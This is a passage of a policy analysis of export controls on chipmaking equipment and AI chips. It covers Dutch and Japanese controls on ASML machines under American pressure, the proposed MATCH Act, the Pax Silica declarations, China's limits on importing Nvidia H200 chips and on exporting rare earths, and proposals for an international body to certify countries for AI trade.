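In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The licence expired in 2019, before ASML had delivered the machine, and the government did not renew it. American officials had lobbied The Hague for months, and reportedly raised the sale when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House that July. They had also looked into blocking the sale under US law, but the machine contained too few American parts. The Netherlands passed no new law and announced no ban, but Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, dates the bar on ASML's most advanced machines in China to 2019.

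In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and pressed its allies to follow. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said that the Netherlands would not copy the American rules one for one. In late January 2023 US, Dutch and Japanese officials nevertheless reached an understanding in Washington. They published no text, so outsiders can only infer its terms from what each government did next.

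On 1 September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring export licences for its more advanced immersion machines, those that can align one layer of a chip with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. ASML disclosed on 1 January 2024 that the government had also partly revoked an existing licence, affecting a small number of Chinese customers.

The United States had already gone further in October 2023, when it imposed its own licence requirement on two slightly older ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories. These machines align layers to within 2.4 nanometres. The United States claimed authority over them however little American content they had, but waived the claim if the exporting country controlled the same machines itself. The Netherlands added them to its own control list on 7 September 2024, and ASML could then apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government had recovered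 the right to decide on these exports by adopting the control that the United States wanted. In April 2025 it extended its licence requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment.

### The foreign direct product rule as a threat

US export law can apply to a machine built in the Netherlands in two ways. The first depends on how much of the machine's value comes from controlled US parts. The usual threshold for China is 25 percent, which is why the US could not block the 2019 sale. The second is the foreign direct product rule, which can apply even to a machine with no American parts. The US used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei in Taiwan.

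On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the rule to a long list of chipmaking tools bound for China. A single chip made with American technology could bring a tool under the rule, and practically every modern tool contains one. BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose controls it judged equivalent to its own. Toolmakers in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption.

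The exemption left the Dutch and Japanese governments with formal authority over their own exports. The Dutch government can still grant ASML a licence that the US government would have refused. But if it did so often, BIS could decide that Dutch controls were no longer equivalent and remove the Netherlands from the list. ASML would then probably obey the American rule whatever its own government preferred, because it builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego and sells to Intel and Micron.

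This threat differs from a threat to withhold chips. A country that meets the conditions of a chip licence keeps its chips, but the Netherlands loses Chinese sales whether it imposes a control itself or lets the United States impose it. Suppose a full ban would cost the Dutch €4 billion, and losing control of their own licensing would cost them another €1 billion. They would lose €4 billion for certain by imposing the ban themselves, and €5 billion by refusing, but only if the United States acted. Imposing the ban is then the better choice only if they put the chance of American action above 80 percent (4 ÷ 5). If the United States would accept a milder Dutch control that costs €2 billion, the threshold falls to 40 percent.

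An ally in this position has good reason to offer part of what the United States wants, and to offer it early. The Dutch record fits this fairly well. Each new control covered a limited set of machines, and the 2024 control gave the Netherlands back a decision it had lost the year before.

### How far The Hague and Tokyo agreed with Washington

The Netherlands had its own reasons to restrict these exports. Its intelligence service had named China as the greatest threat to the country's economic security, and in early 2023 ASML reported that a former employee in China had stolen data. In a letter to parliament that March, which did not name China, Schreinemacher said the aims were to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve the Dutch lead in technology. Her successor, Reinette Klever, also justified the 2024 extension on security grounds.

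Ministers would probably have given such reasons whether or not they had yielded to pressure, so the sequence of decisions is better evidence. The 2018 licence is the strongest evidence, because it shows what the Dutch government was willing to approve before the American campaign. The 2024 extension also covered the two models that Washington had singled out. The United States probably determined when the Netherlands acted and which machines it restricted, while the Dutch government's own concerns made it easier to agree.

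Agreement also cost little at first, because ASML could sell every EUV machine it built to customers elsewhere despite the missing licence of 2019. Even after the controls of 2023 and 2024, China accounted for 29.1 percent of the company's net sales in 2025 (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). IO+ puts the share at 33 percent, perhaps because its figure excludes servicing. Either figure suggests that the Dutch controls stopped the most sensitive sales but left most of the Chinese business alone.

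Japan moved at almost the same time, announcing in March 2023 that 23 types of chipmaking equipment would need export licences from that July. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the trade minister, said that Japan had no particular country in mind and wanted to prevent military use of its technology. But exporters could follow a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions, and China was not among them. In the year to March 2024, most of which came after the rules took effect, Tokyo Electron still earned more than 40 percent of its revenue from China. Japan has long worried about China's armed forces, so it may have needed less persuading than the Netherlands. American influence is harder to measure in Japan's case, because no Japanese decision is as revealing as the Dutch licence of 2018.

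### The MATCH Act

A bill now close to passing in Congress would attach deadlines to the threat. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Under the Senate version, as Zhang describes it, American officials would have 150 days after the bill became law to negotiate comparable controls with allies, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose controls on foreign manufacturers itself. If the president signed the bill on 20 December, the first deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and the extended one on 17 August.

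The bill covers immersion machines, including older ones, as well as repairs, software updates and technical help at designated Chinese factories. IO+ reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. On the company's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year. The Dutch government and ASML also argue that the bill would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines. Both have an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, since a Chinese factory that cannot get an ASML machine repaired has a strong reason to buy a worse Chinese one.

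On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators softened one part, so that ASML and the Japanese toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines. An earlier text would have banned the work. The change may make little difference in practice, because the Senate version told officials to refuse most such requests. Another measure in the package, the Chip Security Act, would affect allies as buyers by requiring a way to track or audit advanced AI chips sent abroad.

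The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill for months. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told officials in Washington that both countries wanted to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, but that cooperation had to be voluntary, according to Phoenix TV's *荷兰正式加入美方主导的所谓“硅和平”机制* (2026). By late November he was telling the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that the government was working to stop the bill from passing.

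Other Europeans have taken the Dutch side. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, an article in Global Times, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". It also reports that France's trade minister said all EU instruments remained available, which presumably includes the law that lets the EU retaliate against economic coercion. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in playing up the quarrel.

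The Netherlands could also threaten to withhold ASML's machines, which American chipmakers need to make advanced chips. On 4 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten would not say whether his government might use that position, only that it had to be prepared for everything, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. A Dutch embargo is hard to imagine because it would hurt ASML and every ally that buys chips, and would give the United States a reason to withhold the American parts that ASML needs. A milder reprisal, such as slower cooperation on the next round of controls, is more plausible.

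The bill is meant to push the probability of American action in the earlier calculation towards certainty. That would strengthen the case for a Dutch compromise before the deadline, however angry the ministers sound now. The Dutch response would also test how far the Netherlands agreed with the controls it adopted earlier. If it restricts servicing in the spring of 2027 after publicly fighting the idea, it will be difficult to argue that it wanted the policy all along.

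### What Pax Silica's members signed

The United States has meanwhile tried to organise its suppliers by invitation through Pax Silica, a group of governments led by the State Department that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observed in April that the group seemed to choose members for what they could contribute, such as Japanese factories, Australian minerals or Gulf money.

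At the launch of Pax Silica, the State Department said the group would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it as pressure, and was not meant to isolate any country (VOA). The founding declaration also called for members to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technology. That wording leaves the policies to each government, so a member can take part without adopting any American export controls.

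The group's second main text, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, looked more like a security agreement. All seven founders signed it, along with India, Qatar and the UAE.

Britain was the only European country among the ten signatories. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries the full text, which uses the American phrase "super intelligence", with a footnote that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

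In most of the declaration, the signatories recognise, affirm or reaffirm something. They then define two things worth protecting. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy and digital platforms.

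| Feature | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|
| Duties | A resolve to set up working groups; no duty to change any law or export control |
| List of technologies | None, only a broad definition |
| Deadline | None |
| Monitoring | None |
| Penalty | None |

Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* reports that the signatories agreed to share a list of high-priority technologies, but the declaration's text contains no such promise. The State Department proposes five working groups, on subjects including supply chain cooperation and AI security, and one of them might eventually draw up such a list. On Abbott and colleagues' three dimensions, the declaration has almost no legal obligation, little precision and no delegation.

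A member that ignored the declaration would lose little. The Atlantic Council mentions "concierge" help with buying American AI products, and in June the State Department's Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative, announced faster handling for members' AI-related cargo passing through Panama (The National). These services are useful but hardly enough to make a government rewrite its export law.

### Europe's hesitation

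Some European governments feared that the group would demand more than its texts require. France called it an attempt to "colonize" Europe. France and several other states asked whether joining would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and foreign investment screening, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined on their own. The European Commission wanted governments to join together instead of one by one, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*, and signed for the EU in late June.

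The Netherlands attended the launch in December but did not sign until 23 June, the same week as the Commission. Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch had waited to move with their European partners and hoped to convince Congress that existing limits on ASML were enough. On the trip when he signed, Sjoerdsma also lobbied against the MATCH Act. Joining did not stop the bill, and it is weak evidence that the Netherlands accepted American export policy.

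In the same month, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The statement comes closer to national rules on frontier AI than anything else the group has produced. Helberg had also attacked the EU's technology rules in Brussels that April. Neither his criticism nor membership of the group delayed the EU's powers to enforce its duties on frontier models, which took effect in August.

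Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing Helberg's remarks to the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration the week after the ceremony. There seems to have been no announcement by 5 December that any of them had signed. The quarrel over ASML would be an obvious reason for the Dutch to wait, but a slow approval process could explain the delay just as well.

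### How the United States treated members

Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Four days later, BIS put Singapore on its list of five high-risk countries for AI chips. Malaysia, which was not among the members that The National named in June, was also on the list. BIS may have had good grounds, given the Megaspeed affair, but membership evidently did not exempt Singapore.

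The UAE did much better under the July rule, but probably more because it helped in the war against Iran than because it belongs to Pax Silica. Its signature in San Francisco did not remove the expiry date on G42's access. The two cases suggest that Washington decides on chips country by country, separately from Pax Silica.

Access to models has been no more secure. The National reports that in June, the month of the group's second summit, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its newest models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside". The order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. Asked about the order, a State Department representative said that American technological dominance was compatible with protecting critical technologies, and that the coalition was built on that understanding.

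## China under US chip controls, and its rare-earth licences

China can respond to American conditions in ways that Malaysia and the UAE cannot. It has its own chip designers and leading AI developers, so it can replace part of what the United States withholds. It also processes most of the world's rare earths and can refuse to export them. These 17 metals are used in the magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines.

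### From a ban to a 25 percent cut

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the limits, and a year later the US government tightened the rules to cover them, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Nvidia then made the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits, for its Chinese customers.

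In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20 as well. Three months later it quietly told Nvidia it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that the brief ban alarmed Beijing and that officials began steering Chinese companies towards domestic chips. By November 2025 Beijing had barred its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent a few years earlier to almost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

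That December, Trump went further and said he had agreed with President Xi Jinping that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the sales. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 but was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such chips and began judging each application individually.

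Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number that went to American customers, Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The testing also let the government collect its share, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they enter the United States as imports on their way to China and customs officials can charge a 25 percent duty on them.

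The stopover also worried the Chinese government, which feared that the chips might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. This condition, which made the sales easier to defend in Washington, therefore gave Beijing a reason to refuse them.

These conditions applied to Nvidia and its customers, and none required the Chinese government to change a law or an AI policy. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, two of those customers, Alibaba and ByteDance, suggested edits to the draft conditions, which he passed on to US officials. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of the edits.

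### The chips Beijing would not let in

Chinese officials began limiting purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip as soon as Washington allowed them. In January, the officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special cases, such as university research. Nvidia received its first US licence, for a small number of the chips, in February. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors she did not know whether China would let any of them in, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*.

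By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the buyers held back after guidance from Beijing. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Yet between December and May his department had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

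In August Beijing allowed the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licences. It also required companies to keep most of the chips Washington allowed them to buy outside the mainland, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). A Chinese company that wanted an H200 on the mainland therefore needed permission from both governments.

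Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the three months to 25 October. On 17 November Kress announced that the company had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. By then several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, and an H200 costs several times that. The number in Hong Kong may be too high, or Nvidia may not have counted most of those sales yet.

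Licensed chip sales to China remained legal into December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended sales to China in remarks to Congress on 1 December.

### China's computing power

Chip controls can limit China's capabilities without changing its government's decisions. Binding power concerns those decisions, but the limits determine how much pressure Beijing is under.

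Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and China's share had been falling. The estimate excludes machines that Chinese developers rent abroad. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to restrict these rentals.

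China also gets some chips through smuggling. It recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade statistics often differ for legitimate reasons, though a sixfold difference is rare.

China's factories fall far short of filling the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's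 own demand outstrips supply*. Malaysia and Thailand therefore cannot count on Huawei to replace Nvidia, even if they are willing to risk American penalties.

Chip for chip, Huawei is more than four years behind Nvidia in raw speed. Its Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is about the same as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and its H200, announced in 2023. Tom's Hardware lists the H200 at twice that speed, but the higher figure counts a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. By early 2027 Nvidia will be two generations past the H100 and H200.

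Huawei compensates by connecting very large numbers of chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts such totals into H100s by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. The Ascend 950DT performs 1 × 10^15 operations per second and the H100 1.979 × 10^15, so the plan comes to

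160,000 × 1 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 81,000 H100 chips.

The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier country import about 50,000 chips over three years. DeepSeek wants Huawei chips to run its models, but leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia to train theirs.

### A gap of months in the models

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than these hardware figures suggest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each major open-weight model on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows daily until a better open model appears.

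Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. China therefore led the United States by about three months in open models but trailed it in closed ones.

Other estimates are slightly larger. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open models in the first part of 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). Trump claimed in September that the United States led by "at least a year", without giving a measure. He may have been counting unreleased models, which these comparisons exclude.

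China has thus stayed within a few months of the best public models with about a twentieth of the computing power. This is probably partly because reaching a level of performance takes fewer resources once someone else has shown how. American officials also want to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

Qian identifies the volume of advanced chips and memory as the main limit on China's computing power in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. The shortage leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, and makes it harder for those companies to attract Chinese researchers working in America. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run inefficient chips but cannot make up for the chips it lacks.

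It is difficult to say how much of the gap the controls caused. China might have caught up if it had been able to buy chips freely since 2022, or its developers might still be a few months behind for other reasons. The controls have limited how many experiments Chinese companies can run, and probably how many customers they can serve, more clearly than they have limited how good the companies' best model is.

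### Self-reliance instead of concessions

Beijing has not visibly given up any part of its AI policy in exchange for chips. It could hardly have done so under the H200 terms, which required no such concession. It did change its import policy, moving it away from what Nvidia and the Trump administration wanted.

Huawei's Xu acknowledged that Chinese chips are slower, but said that their supply is certain and that China will not accept outsiders deciding what it may have. He also said that Huawei's AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Analysts expect domestic suppliers to take 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei can dominate that market even if its output is as low as Epoch AI estimates, because its main rival has nearly left.

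In the compliance formula, the American reversals weakened China's incentive to make concessions, because Beijing had little reason to think that conceding would make its chip supply safer. Washington allowed H20 sales to China, banned them and allowed them again within a few months. If China had changed a law in January 2026 to secure a supply of H200s, Nvidia would still have stopped shipping them in November.

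Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, while a total ban pushes the country to build its own industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes the sales because he thinks they would help Chinese chipmakers. Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome. The H20 ban does seem to have hastened China's move to domestic chips, which supports Huang on that point, although Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency in semiconductors for many years.

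His argument is weaker on whether chip sales would make China dependent on the United States. Huawei cannot fill the orders it already has, so an H200 sold to China today would mostly add to the country's computing power instead of taking a customer from Huawei. Beijing can also prevent dependence on American chips, and protect Huawei, by refusing import licences whenever it likes.

Refusing American chips deprives China of computing power. If there really were 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they had the same peak speed as about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, more than seven times DeepSeek's planned order. Beijing has reduced the loss by letting companies use American chips outside the mainland, where they add computing power without displacing domestic suppliers from Chinese data centres. But it has still accepted less capability now to be less exposed later, and of the four possible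 outcomes this is closest to refusal.

### China's licences for rare earths

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths. It accounts for about 60 percent of mining, 90 percent of processing and 94 percent of permanent-magnet manufacturing, according to Hindustan Times. The processing share matters more than the mining share, because a country with its own ore may still have to send it to China.

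China first used minerals to respond to US chip controls in December 2024. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons, shortly after the Biden administration tightened its rules on chip technology. In April 2025, after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

In October 2025 China extended its licensing rules to goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. A German company selling a $200,000 machine containing $200 worth of Chinese rare earths could have needed Beijing's permission. The United States has a similar rule for foreign goods with US parts, but its usual threshold for exports to China is 25 percent, which is 250 times as high. Other Chinese rules in the same package covered battery technology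 and industrial diamonds.

The United States had also extended its own controls in late September, when BIS issued the "affiliates rule", which applied its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. After China announced its October rules, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China then suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule until 10 November 2026. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), a law firm's commentary, treats the two suspensions as parallel steps. They were part of a broader deal in which the United States also cut a tariff by 10 percentage points and China promised to buy soybeans (Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement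 with China*). In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| China's October 2025 rules, including the 0.1 percent threshold | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027; ordinary licences still necessary, and sales for US military use still banned |
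| US affiliates rule (September 2025) | Put off until November 2026 in the original deal; the truce now runs to 10 January 2027 |

The delay of the affiliates rule is the clearest sign in any of these cases that another country's leverage changed American export policy. BIS had already issued the rule, and Washington suspended it for a year within weeks of China's announcement. Nobody can say how much the rare earths contributed, because the deal included much else, but it seems unlikely that soybeans alone would have been enough.

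Neither side's threats made the other drop all its controls. The United States still refused to sell China its best chips, and China kept the rare-earth licences it had introduced in April. Those licences alone give Beijing a good deal of control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at the September 2026 summit, almost a year into the truce, the White House was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels".

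### The response to the November rule

On 16 November 2026, during the truce and three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips. China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law to control conduct in another. China's own 0.1 percent rule had the same reach, which makes the complaint less persuasive. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

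A week later, China instead extended its relief on mineral exports. By then, South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers because of the US rule, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. The threat of Chinese retaliation had failed to prevent a new US control, and Beijing did not immediately carry out the threat.

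China had good reasons to wait. A rare-earth embargo would have ended a truce that also protects Chinese exporters, and Washington was about to propose a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. An embargo would also have encouraged other countries to pay for their own mines and refineries, one of Pax Silica's aims. Beijing extended the relief for only two months, which let it keep threatening an embargo during the negotiations. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research institute, points out in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Alaska Native News, 2026) that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce. China's restraint in November is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in January if the talks failed.

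### Companies between two sets of rules

China also has an Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in 2021, which forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. A Chinese company harmed by this can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

In May 2025 BIS warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's Ascend chips. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who followed the American restrictions could be breaking the 2021 law. If Beijing applied the same reasoning to the rule on remote access, a company could break one government's law by obeying the other's, as the consultants Okun and Viterale observe in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*.

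Suppose a data centre in Johor evicts a large Chinese tenant to keep its supply of Nvidia chips. The tenant might sue in Shanghai. If the operator has no property, customers or staff in China, a judgment there would do it little harm, and the American threat would be much stronger. An operator with a Chinese parent company, or one that buys most of its cooling equipment from China, has far more to lose. Many operators will try to avoid the problem by giving a commercial reason for ending the lease.

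Informal punishment may worry them more than the law does. Okun and Viterale recall that South Korean companies suffered after their government accepted an American missile defence system, and that Australian companies suffered after their government questioned the origins of Covid-19. Neither case depended on this law. Such pressure is hard to challenge because Beijing does not have to admit to it.

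Greg Poling, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said the United States is telling companies to choose between high-end US chips and Chinese customers. That overstates the rule, which still allows a data centre to rent a limited amount of computing power to Chinese companies without a licence. But a cautious operator may well act as though it had to choose, because it has to satisfy its chip suppliers as well as BIS.

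### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

While their governments were restricting each other's supplies, Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has two or three sentences on the subject and gives November as the date of the next exchange. China's foreign ministry, in its own account, described the dialogue and the channel as part of an eight-point consensus (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

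Neither account described limits on what either country might develop. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to a rival.

The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA, and senior officials still had to contact one another directly. Bessent said the two sides would use the Shenzhen meeting to discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share methods for testing advanced systems. Shared test methods would come closer to influencing frontier development than anything in the chip licences, but so far the two sides have only planned to discuss them.

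Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency used broader language, reporting that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

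Neither government has explained how the military pledge would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is unclear what counts as a major operation, or whether a commander who approves a list of targets in a few seconds has been involved in the decision. Neither side has described any way to check the other's weapons.

Access to chips and minerals does not appear to depend on the pledge or the talks. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview promised to keep the chip restrictions. China extended its minerals relief to fit the tariff truce, without mentioning AI safety. If either government abandoned the talks, it would lose a way to prevent misunderstandings in a crisis, which could be very valuable, but it would not lose access to chips or magnets.

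The military pledge may hold anyway, because neither leader is likely to want a machine to start a war. Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If both armed forces keep people in charge, they would probably have done so without the meeting in Shenzhen.

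## Proposals to certify countries for AI trade

None of the American conditions on chips requires a country to make its AI developers test their models. Several proposals for a worldwide regime would add this requirement. Someone would judge how well each country regulates frontier AI, and other countries could refuse to trade with those that fall short. No such regime exists yet, so all the evidence on whether it would bind states is indirect.

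### An organisation that certifies countries

In 2023, Trager and colleagues published a detailed proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum safety standards for civilian AI and certify countries, not companies, for meeting them. Its inspectors would check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them, much as FATF's evaluators grade both laws and results. A country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly but would still impose any penalties itself.

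The organisation would leave punishment to its members, who would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. The ban would cover a chatbot trained in such a country, and also a car designed with that chatbot. Members could also refuse to sell chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries.

Within each certified country, the national regulator would license three things:

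- Frontier models. Before training one, a developer would submit its plans and a risk assessment. The regulator would check that the developer had used the hardware it declared, and would control how others could use the finished model.
- The companies that train them. Each would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past.
- Large data centres. Operators would account for every advanced chip they bought, report customers who were training frontier models, and refuse computing power to unlicensed developers.

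Governments could choose how to write these rules into their own law, so they would keep formal sovereignty. But the condition would constrain how they treat their own frontier developers.

### The 2023 thresholds today

Trager and colleagues suggested, as examples, licensing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), OpenAI had already used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the compute threshold, to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

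The computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). If that pace has held since September 2023, training computation has grown about 90-fold, and the equivalent threshold would now be close to 10^26 FLOP. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 and the EU's is 10^25. The chip limit has become outdated in the same way. At 10^15 operations per second each, 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26.

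Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a computation threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to fall over time, while one meant to catch the leading models has to rise. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using tests that show when a new model matches older ones with less computation.

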